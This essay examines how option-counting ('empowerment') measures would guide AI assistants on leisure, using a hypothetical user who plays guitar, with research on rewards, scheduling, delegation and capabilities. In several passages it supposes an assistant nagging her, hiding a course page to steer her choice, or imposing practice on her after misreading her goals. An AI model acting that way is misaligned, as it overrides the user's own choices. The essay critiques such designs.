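This is good evidence that models can write advice that experienced advisers like. It is much weaker evidence about leisure, because everyone who posts on the forum has already decided that they need more discipline. If Ada wrote there that she keeps playing the guitar when she should be studying, a good reply by the forum's standards would help her study. The raters judged whether replies were effective, clear, respectful and personal, but not whether the poster had a problem. They judged only the replies, so nobody knows whether people who followed the advice were better off.

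Kumar and colleagues also surveyed 148 undergraduates about the kind of assistant they wanted. Many would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one than with a coach. Perhaps they wanted sympathy or didn't want every problem to become a plan for self-improvement.

### Filling in somebody's day

In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a person's characteristics, such as age, education, earnings, race and whether they had a spouse, and asked each model to allocate that person's 24 hours. The study used 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey, who on average spent 247 minutes working, 266 on leisure, 578 on sleep and personal care, and 349 on everything else.

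They then fitted the same formula to the people's days and the models' days. For leisure it is

share of the day = (θ_L · X) / (θ_L · X + θ_W · X + θ_S · X + θ_O · X)

X is a list of a person's characteristics. Each θ is a list of weights for how strongly those characteristics draw a person towards leisure (L), work (W), sleep and personal care (S) or other activities (O). The researchers compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

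Claude 3.7 was the closest to people overall, with a similarity of 0.78 for work. DeepSeek-V3's similarity was 0.42 for leisure but negative for work and sleep, and Qwen-2.5's was negative for all three. Some of the largest errors concerned race. Being Black had a positive weight for leisure in the survey (0.164) but a negative one in the days produced by DeepSeek-V3 (−0.119), Claude 3.7 (−0.100) and GPT-4o (−0.053).

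I would be cautious about the size of these weights. Qi and colleagues set the weights for other activities to zero as a baseline. Taken literally, the formula then gives those activities no time, although people spent nearly six hours a day on them. The models are also out of date.

Comparing weights shows whether a model links leisure to the right kinds of people, but not whether it gives them too little of it. The models were also imitating people, not recommending anything, and a perfect imitation wouldn't necessarily be good advice. An assistant that gave Ada exactly the average 266 minutes would match the survey even if she spent all of them on something she disliked.

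### What the companies ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to treat users. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as to immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and not to encourage more engagement or reliance than is good for them.

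The passage on wellbeing doesn't single out rest or leisure, so a model has to work out how it applies to Ada. The word "long-term" might favour the bookkeeping course, but "flourishing" is a common translation of Aristotle's word for happiness, and happiness as he understood it depended on leisure. Respect for people's own decisions protects Ada's leisure more clearly. If Ada says she is going to play the guitar, Claude could mention the deadline, but it shouldn't keep arguing.

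Askell and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. By the same test, Ada would probably be happy for an assistant to tune her guitar but not to play it for her.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the company's models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. "Empower" has its everyday meaning here and doesn't require the model to count anything. An assistant that kept reminding Ada of the course because the course scores 4 bits would arguably have an agenda, even if its aim was to give her more options.

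All of this describes how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a target and says its models don't yet meet it perfectly. Anthropic also says that training is imperfect.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants' behaviour directly, and one part measures whether they encourage learning. A simulated user, usually a student, asks about something like a statistics problem and wants guidance without the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives real help and leaves the last step to the user.

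A person stuck on a crossword clue wants much the same thing, so the benchmark rewards a skill assistants need when helping with hobbies. But the researchers value learning because it helps people shape the future, and they cite empowerment as a related idea. The crossword solver may only want to enjoy getting the clue. An assistant that took her for a student might follow its hint with practice clues she may not want.

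### Guitar, 8:00 to 9:00

A calendar assistant could also try to protect Ada's playing by booking time for it. However, across 13 studies in *The Calendar Mindset* (2016), Gabriela Tonietto and Selin Malkoc found that people who scheduled a leisure activity looked forward to it and enjoyed it less than people who did it on impulse. Scheduling made films and coffee breaks feel more like work.

In one study, students could get free coffee and cookies during final exams. Some had a ticket for a specific time, and others could come at any point in a two-hour window. Those with a specific time enjoyed the break less. Rough plans didn't have this effect, which suggests that the harm comes from the fixed time rather than from planning itself.

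Ada's assistant could therefore keep the whole evening clear and let her start when she likes. An option count might favour the same plan if a flexible start leaves more later states within her reach. But some leisure needs a set time. A band can't rehearse if its members arrive at different times over two hours, so it should fix a start time even if that makes the rehearsal slightly less enjoyable. A busy parent who never books a free evening may never get one.

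In *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment* (2021), Tonietto, Malkoc and two colleagues found that people who regard leisure as a waste of time enjoy it less, especially when they do it as an end in itself. This is a reason for an option-counting assistant not to share its scores. If it told Ada every evening that playing the guitar had added nothing to her options, she might come to see playing as a waste of time and enjoy it less.

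In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin reported six experiments in which measuring activities such as colouring, walking and reading tended to make people do more of them but enjoy them less. People were also less inclined to carry on afterwards. Etkin argues that a running count draws attention to output, so the activity begins to feel like work.

Counting the minutes Ada plays might therefore get her to practise more, at least for a while. That could be a fair trade if she is preparing for a wedding, but it's a bad one if she plays for its own sake. An assistant that looked only at the minutes would still record it as a success.

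### Rewards for drawing

An older line of research becomes relevant when a prize is added to the count. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published its most famous experiment in 1973, with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the certificate as a surprise, and gave a third group nothing.

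A week or two later, the researchers put the pens out during free play and watched through a one-way mirror. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent 8.6 percent of their time drawing, compared with 16.7 percent for children who had received nothing and 18.1 percent for those who had been surprised with a certificate. The researchers called this overjustification. On their account, a child who draws to get a certificate comes to see drawing as a way to get certificates.

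In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards and motivation. Their main outcome was how much people did the activity once they were free to stop, and they measured effects in standard deviations.

| Reward | Effect on later free choice |
|---|---|
| Promised for doing the activity | −0.40 |
| Promised for finishing it | −0.36 |
| Promised for doing it well | −0.28 |
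| Unexpected | about 0 |
| Praise | +0.33 |

These are small to medium effects. The effects of promised rewards on how interesting people said the activity was were smaller still.

Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce reached a more favourable conclusion about rewards in 2001, after reviewing 145 experiments. They found that rewards increased motivation for boring tasks. On interesting tasks, rewards for reaching a standard did not reduce motivation and sometimes increased it. Much of this dispute is about how to group the experiments. Even Cameron and her colleagues found that motivation fell when people expected a tangible reward for an interesting activity and the reward depended little on how well they did it.

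Researchers who ran later experiments disagree about what the harm is. Kou Murayama and colleagues (2010) had 28 people play a simple game of stopping a watch at exactly five seconds. Those who had earned money for it were less likely to play in a later break, and brain areas that respond to reward became less active once the payments stopped. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky (2017) also found that people did a task less when payments ended, but people soon went back to doing it as much as before, or more. They concluded that people wanted a break after working hard for a reward, and had not lost interest.

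The riskiest reward Ada's assistant could offer is therefore something like a badge for playing five evenings in a row, because she would expect it and get it just for turning up. Like the children's certificate, a badge can carry this risk without being cash. Telling her that the new song sounds good is much safer, as long as it's true. If Goswami and Urminsky are right, even the badge might reduce her playing for only a few evenings. A reward could well be a good idea for the bookkeeping course, which she takes mainly for its results.

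### What people want to hand over

An assistant can also do the activity itself. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Each person rated nine of the researchers' 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

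People were most willing to hand over travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51). Leisure was not a separate area. The closest area, creative work and content creation, averaged 1.93, and 18 percent of answers there were "none".

The survey also asked people how worried they were that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform the activity. Those who worried more wanted less automation. After adjustment for other answers, each step up the five-point worry scale went with a drop of 0.077 points in desired automation, or about 0.3 points from no worry to extreme worry. Each step of trust in the AI went with a rise of 0.473 points, or about 1.9 points from no trust to complete trust.

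Most of the scenarios were about getting something done, like booking a trip or scheduling an appointment, which few people find fulfilling, so the results don't show that people care little about doing things themselves. The researchers estimated a single average effect across all nine areas. The effect could be much stronger for knitting or fishing, or it could be weaker, since nobody has measured it. All the participants had used AI before, and most had a positive view of it.

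People who wanted at least some automation werequestioned about how the AI should work. In 66 percent of the usable answers, they asked it to help or work alongside them, and in 48 percent they asked it to carry out the task. About a quarter of the answers included both. One person wanted a language tutor that would adapt to their level and track their progress. That is sensible for someone who needs the language, but Etkin's results suggest that someone learning Italian for fun might welcome it less.

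Wheeler and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which people felt less ownership of text an AI had written for them, and young professionals felt they had accomplished less when ChatGPT removed the challenge from their work. In such cases the person loses something even though the task gets done, as a chess player does when an engine shows her the winning move.

### A rule for code, applied to knitting

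People can say in a survey what they want to keep. An assistant that doesn't ask them needs a rule, and Ellis and colleagues gave their coding assistant one for how much to write before it hands back to the programmer. They trained the assistant on programs that people had already written, using a second language model to judge how predictable the next stretch of text was:

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ p(next i pieces of text | text so far) < η

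Here p is the probability that the second model gives to what the programmer wrote, and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. The rule picks the longest stretch whose probability stays above 2^(−η), which is 50 percent when η is 1.

Suppose the next five pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, each given the pieces before it. As each piece is added, the combined probability falls from 0.98 to 0.93, 0.84, 0.67 and then 0.27. The assistant should therefore write the first four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer.

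Having an assistant type the predictable parts works well for code. In a study with 18 people, programmers accepted this assistant's suggestions 31 percent more often than a rival assistant's, and they later deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. A predictable action carries little information about the future, so it adds little to empowerment. When a programmer types a line that anyone could have guessed, her choices make almost no difference to what comes next, so she loses almost no influence if a machine types it.

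The following example is an inference, because Ellis and colleagues never proposed the rule for hobbies. Suppose a woman is knitting the plain back of a jumper, and a machine can take over at any point. If the probability that each stitch is like the last is, say, 0.999, then with the same 50 percent limit the machine would offer to knit the next 692 stitches. That's nearly seven rows of 100, or about 28 minutes of knitting at 25 stitches a minute. She could then knit one stitch herself, and the machine would offer to knit another 692.

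She would still choose the wool, the colours and the shape of the neck. This would suit someone who loves designing jumpers and hates making them, and many such people already own knitting machines. But plenty of knitters like the plain rows best, because they can talk or listen to the radio while their hands are busy. The rule would take those rows away. It would also take away Ada's three easy songs, which are completely predictable.

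She could refuse the offer, just as the programmers could reject a suggestion. An assistant that learned from refusals would soon leave her knitting alone. But it would then be relying on her preferences, and the empowerment method was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Predictability is a good sign of drudgery in code but a poor one elsewhere. Washing up is as predictable as plain knitting, so a rule based only on how easily a machine could predict the next movement will treat them alike, even though most people would gladly give up washing up and people often knit for pleasure.

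### Time freed from chores

If an assistant does the washing-up, Ada has more time for the guitar. This is the strongest argument for letting machines take over tasks, and the 2026 evidence on generative AI gives it some support.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) uses a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used generative AI for work in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported little or no change. The time people saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with how much more they produced.

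Suh and Oh conclude that workers kept much of the gain as leisure on the job. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in every 40 hours. People who saved more time also reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even when their output hadn't changed.

All these figures depend on workers' own estimates of what their weeks would have been like without AI. The survey also defined leisure broadly, as any part of the working day that was not active work, including breaks and idle time. Half an hour spent at a desk waiting until it's acceptable to go home would count, though it isn't leisure in Aristotle's sense. Suh and Oh add that workers could also be worse off if AI takes the fulfilling tasks and leaves them the dull ones.

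Workers do not always keep the time they save. People in jobs more exposed to generative AI work longer hours and may have less leisure, according to a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues cited in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026).

Blank and colleagues looked at homes instead, using browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to estimate how useful a chatbot would be to it. They then used that estimate to predict which households would take up ChatGPT, and compared how browsing changed. They didn't simply compare users with non-users because a new job or a new baby might change both a family's use of ChatGPT and its free time.

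Researchers estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied the time households spent on leisure websites by about four and a half and raised leisure's share of browsing by some 30 percentage points. Time on productive tasks, such as job searches and education, stayed the same, even counting time in ChatGPT. People used ChatGPT mostly around those productive tasks. The researchers conclude that it made the tasks roughly twice as efficient and that households used the time saved for leisure.

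The size of the effect should be treated with some caution because the estimate depends on a modest difference in adoption. A household one standard deviation higher on the usefulness score was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The estimate also assumes that, after adjustment for factors such as age, income and region, the kind of browsing a household did in 2021 was related to later changes in its leisure only through ChatGPT use.

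If productive browsing didn't shrink and leisure browsing grew, people must have spent more time on their computers altogether. The extra hours came from activities the records don't cover, which include phone use and everything offline. Perhaps ChatGPT shortened people's paperwork and phone calls. But the hours could also have come from sleep, dinner with friends or playing the guitar, in which case the households would have swapped one kind of leisure for another.

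## Ways to make the measure register activities

None of the assistants in those studies counted options, so a designer could still change the measure before anyone relies on it. Five possible changes are easiest to compare using the evening when Ada is rested and the last unit of her course is due. The original measure gives 3 bits each to playing the guitar, going to bed early and staring at the wall, and 4 bits to working on the course.

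### Goals that last an hour

A goal could cover a stretch of time instead of an end state, as in the version of Heitzig and Potham's measure that uses whole paths. The score then depends on how many paths start from the present moment, including the trivial path that ends there.

Suppose Ada knows three songs, which she can play in six orders, and the course unit has three exercises, which she can also do in any order. If she has played, she has nine paths at bedtime, because she can stop there or go on to one of her eight outcomes. If she has studied, she has 17. The table shows her score at eight o'clock, when she has chosen an activity but not started it, ignoring delays and mistakes.

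| Activity | Ways to do it | Paths from eight o'clock | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staring at the wall | 1 | 1 + 1 × 9 = 10 | 3.3 |
| Guitar | 6 | 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 | 5.8 |
| Course | 6 | 1 + 6 × 17 = 103 | 6.7 |
| Television with 100 channels | 100 | 1 + 100 × 9 = 901 | 9.8 |

The guitar now scores higher than the wall, but only because it offers more variety, and by that standard television scores highest of all. The measure still counts paths because Ada could take them. Her score falls while she plays, from 55 paths at eight o'clock to nine at bedtime.

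A goal can also refer to the past. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives full credit for a goal that already holds, so "Ada has played tonight" could be a goal that stays attained after she puts the guitar away. She would then have nine goals (3.17 bits) after playing and eight after staring at the wall. Unlike the ninth outcome discussed earlier, this goal depends on whether she actually plays.

The credit is small, though, and it shrinks as Ada's other options grow. If she had 800 other goals, having played would add less than 0.002 bits. A designer could increase the credit by listing each minute of playing as a separate goal, which would give Ada 68 goals after an hour, or 6.1 bits, and put the guitar well ahead of the course. The designer would in effect be deciding how much the hour is worth by choosing how finely to divide it.

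### A bonus for playing

Writing that value down as a number would be more open. Suppose the assistant adds 0.6 bits to the score for each evening Ada plays the guitar. Tonight the course would add 1 bit, so the assistant backs the course. A second course would add only 0.58 bits, so from tomorrow the assistant backs the guitar.

This works fairly well. If Ada is exhausted, the assistant still favors sleep, because an early night scores 3 bits and playing the guitar scores 2.6. On her last evening, when nothing she does can affect her options, playing scores 0.6 and everything else scores zero.

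But the plan depends heavily on how often the assistant counts her options. Suppose it plans 30 evenings ahead and each course takes one evening. If it counts her options once, at the end of the month, she takes one course and plays on the other 29 evenings. If it counts them every morning and adds up the results, a course taken early adds its gain to every later count, while an evening of guitar adds 0.6 only once. The best plan is then 21 courses followed by nine evenings of guitar.

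Somebody also has to choose the number. With a single count at the end of the month, any value between 0.58 and 1 leads to one course, while 0.5 leads to two and 1.1 to none. A designer who set the same value for everyone would credit guitar playing even for people who hate it. Ada can choose better, and she doesn't need to think in bits. If she would give up an evening's playing to qualify for a first new job but not for a second, her value is between 0.58 and 1. But it may be lower after five evenings of guitar in a row, and higher after a bad day.

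With a flow score, the designer would still face the problem of setting an exchange rate with the measure of options, even though I(M; E) is also in bits. A single round of Rock, Paper, Scissors carries 1.58 bits, more than Ada gains from qualifying as a bookkeeper, but nobody would conclude that she should play a round instead of finishing the course. A flow score would also rank slot machines above three easy songs, and collecting it every evening could make playing less enjoyable.

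Even with the right number, the bonus is flawed because the assistant earns it whenever Ada plays, including on evenings when she would rather read but the assistant has nagged her into picking up the guitar.

### A floor under Ada's options

A designer who doesn't want to assign a value to playing could use the option count only to rule activities out. If the minimum is 3 bits, the guitar, the course and an early night all pass when Ada is rested, and she chooses among them. Staring at the wall also passes, but this does no harm because the assistant isn't recommending it. When she is exhausted, only the early night passes, so the assistant has a reason to warn her that she may miss the race.

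Heitzig and Potham mention this kind of constraint, under which an AI could pursue some other aim as long as people's long-term power didn't fall over time or drop below its starting level. In one version, the AI helps the person it works for while learning that person's goals, but may take only actions that keep everyone's combined power from declining in the long run. They warn that such a constraint could leave the AI with a problem that has no solution.

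Ada's evening shows how easily that could happen. She starts with 4 bits, because the course is still open to her, and has 3 left if she plays. If hers is the only power that counts, a rule against any decline forbids the assistant to help her play. If she will play whatever the assistant does, the rule permits none of its possible actions, because a decline will follow every one.

A fixed floor of 3 bits avoids this problem, but Ada may fall below it through illness or old age. On her last evening her score is zero, and no activity can raise it to any positive floor. The designer could tell the assistant to get as close to the floor as possible, but then the assistant would be maximizing her options again when she has the fewest.

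A better rule would cover only losses that the assistant causes. The assistant couldn't cancel her place in the race or carelessly let her enrolment lapse, but it wouldn't have to stop her from deliberately missing the deadline. Some cases would still be borderline. If the assistant holds her messages while she plays, and one of them is a reminder about the deadline, it has arguably caused the loss.

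The level of the floor matters as well, since a floor of 4 bits would rule out the guitar. But the floor is much easier to choose than the bonus, because it only has to mark the point at which Ada would be in trouble. Above that point, the assistant can use the floor to confirm that the guitar is acceptable, but not to decide whether tonight is a good night to keep her phone quiet.

### Learning what Ada wants

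The assistant could learn what Ada enjoys and count her options only for the long term. Jacob Cannell suggested this division. In a comment on the forum post *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, he conceded that it seems hard to avoid modelling short-term rewards explicitly.

Cannell did not use learned values throughout because, according to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so fixing a mistaken version of them in a powerful AI could be disastrous. This is a good reason not to build Ada's love of the guitar into a fifty-year plan, but a weaker objection to an assistant that updates its model of her every week.

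Cannell also suggested that the AI's discount rate, which sets how much less it values later options than earlier ones, should match people's own. This wouldn't help Ada much. A steep discount would shrink the course's lead over the guitar but give playing no value, so the guitar could at most tie with the course.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a different mixture. Their metric normally gives every possible goal the same weight, but it could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them, and revise the weights as it learns. Suppose the list has 17 goals: Ada's 16 possible outcomes for the month, and having played tonight. If the assistant gives playing a weight of w and divides the rest equally, the totals inside the logarithm are

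guitar: w + (1 − w)/2  course: 1 − w

With equal weights, the assistant's probability w that she wants to play tonight is 1/17, and the course wins easily. The guitar wins once w is above 1/3.

It can become that sure only by watching Ada or asking her, so this fix requires it to infer her goals, which option counting was supposed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham designed their metric for an AI that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, on the grounds that goals change and that the same behaviour can fit different goals.

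Goals are particularly hard to infer from leisure. Suppose Ada has played on eight of her last ten free evenings. She may love playing, want to perform at weddings or be avoiding her bookkeeping, and all three would look much the same to her assistant. If its list of goals includes performing but not playing for its own sake, it might conclude that she wants a career and fill her evenings with scale practice. The goal-guessing robot in Du and colleagues' experiment failed in the same way when the true goal was missing from its list.

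The assistant's guesses could also be self-fulfilling. If it expects Ada to play, keeps the evening clear and leaves the guitar out, she will probably play more, and it will become more confident in its guess. Heitzig and Potham recognize the general problem that a prediction can affect what it predicts. They also mention letting the AI unlearn goals over time, which would help if Ada gave up the guitar for pottery.

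These problems are real, but a wrong guess about one evening does little damage if Ada can correct it. She can say "I'm not practising, I'm just playing", and a good assistant will stop suggesting scales. The case against inference is much stronger when the AI is planning decades ahead or can't easily be stopped.

### Clearing the way

A more modest assistant would wait for Ada to choose an activity and then remove obstacles to it, so it would never have to rank one activity above another. If she picked up the guitar, it would silence her phone and order the string she is missing. If she opened the course page instead, it would find her notes.

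Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that follows their metric to do some of this anyway, by removing obstacles and "getting out of the way", but a test that Cannell describes shows that this isn't guaranteed. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues built a simulated assistant that tried to keep another agent's choices open. With a long planning horizon, it let the agent go down a tunnel to a reward, but with a short one, it blocked the tunnel because the agent would have fewer choices inside. Ada's evening with the guitar leads to nothing that the measure counts, so a longer horizon wouldn't make the assistant step aside, but a rule that tells it to help with whatever she has chosen would.

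The rule needs to distinguish obstacles to an activity from difficulties that are part of it. A broken string is an obstacle, but a difficult chord change may be the reason she is playing that song. As with the climber and the cable car, the assistant should remove the obstacles and leave the difficulties alone unless she asks for help.

It also has to decide whether Ada has really chosen the guitar over the course. If she has forgotten that the unit is due tonight, she hasn't, and a reminder would be kind, though several would be nagging.

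One of Heitzig and Potham's models supports asking once. A person tells an AI to do A or B and gives the wrong order one time in ten. Each exchange takes time, which lowers the value of the result by 1 percent. If the AI obeys at once, its score for giving her what she wants is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm the order, the score rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers the score very slightly, because the added delay and chance of a slip outweigh the benefit of catching more mistakes. Ada may be more or less forgetful than the person in the model, but the pattern is plausible. One question is worth the interruption because a missed deadline can't be undone.

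The modest assistant has more trouble when Ada asks, "What should I do tonight?" She hasn't chosen anything, so it has no obstacles to clear away, and refusing to answer would be unhelpful. It could tell her that the unit is due at midnight, that she slept badly on Tuesday and that she hasn't played since Sunday. But it has to choose which facts to mention, and reasons for the course are easier to put into words than reasons for playing, since "you like it" may not sound like a reason in the way that "you could apply for bookkeeping jobs" does.

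The assistant could also ask what she is in the mood for, which is the most direct way to infer her goal, or give an opinion and say it is only that. Either way, a good adviser needs some idea of what makes an evening worth having. This repair therefore works better for an assistant that handles calendars and lights than for one that people talk to.

### Fasting and starving

Each of these repairs requires deciding whether the assistant should value only what Ada can do, or also what she does. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve combinations of functionings. Functionings can be restful. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, gives the example of lying peacefully in the grass, so Ada is functioning when she lies in bed listening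 to the rain.

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, compares Gandhi on hunger strike with a victim of famine. Both went without food, but Gandhi could have eaten. Anyone who looked only at nourishment would miss this difference, which is a strong argument for taking options into account.

Two people with the same capabilities can also lead very different lives. Suppose Ada and her neighbour can both play, study or rest on any free evening. Ada plays, while her neighbour means to do something but spends every evening worrying about what to choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* concludes from Sen's example that an evaluation should take account of both achievements and freedom.

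Nussbaum and Sen nevertheless think that governments should generally aim at capabilities, mainly out of respect for people's choices. A policy that gives people the means to be healthy, rather than making them healthy, does not override those who would rather live differently. Sen similarly argues that immigrants should be free to keep their ancestral customs, but that this does not justify making them do so. People also disagree about religion and the good life, and a government takes sides less often if it promotes opportunities rather than particular activities.

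The best defence of counting options is that an assistant that valued only Ada's freedom to play the guitar would have no reason to nag her to play. One that valued her playing might turn it into a duty, just as the 0.6-bit bonus gave the assistant a reason to nag her.

But the defence doesn't support an assistant that maximises her options. That assistant takes sides too, since it favours the course whenever it scores higher. Nussbaum wants to bring everyone above a threshold for each of ten central capabilities, one of which is play, and holds that no single number can combine them without distortion. This approach is much closer to the floor than to the original measure. A person who has plenty of options and chooses to spend an evening playing the guitar is using her freedom as Nussbaum hopes people will. Nussbaum says that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people slept through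 their lives and never used them, though she also thinks that freedom is valuable in itself.

Respecting choice is also compatible with caring about what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes Sen's idea of a "refined functioning", which includes the alternatives a person had. Fasting, for example, is choosing to go hungry when one could eat. Similarly, an assistant could give credit for Ada's playing only if she could easily have done something else, so playing under pressure would get no credit. Playing on her last evening would still get credit, because she can choose between the guitar and her bed even though the choice has no later effects.

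How a person comes to do an activity also matters, not just whether they had alternatives. In Sen's example, Natasha has already decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to. She does what she would have done anyway, but the order still violates her freedom. Sen argues that capabilities can't fully account for this because they don't describe how a result came about. An assistant that hid the course page to make sure Ada played the guitar would wrong her in a similar way, even if she had been about to play.

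Some people can't make the relevant choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely accepted that we owe functionings, not just opportunities, to infants and people with advanced dementia. The encyclopedia's examples are food and health, but music seems to belong with them. If a man who no longer recognizes his family still hums along to the songs of his youth, an assistant in his care home should play them, even though he didn't ask for them and they won't give him more options.
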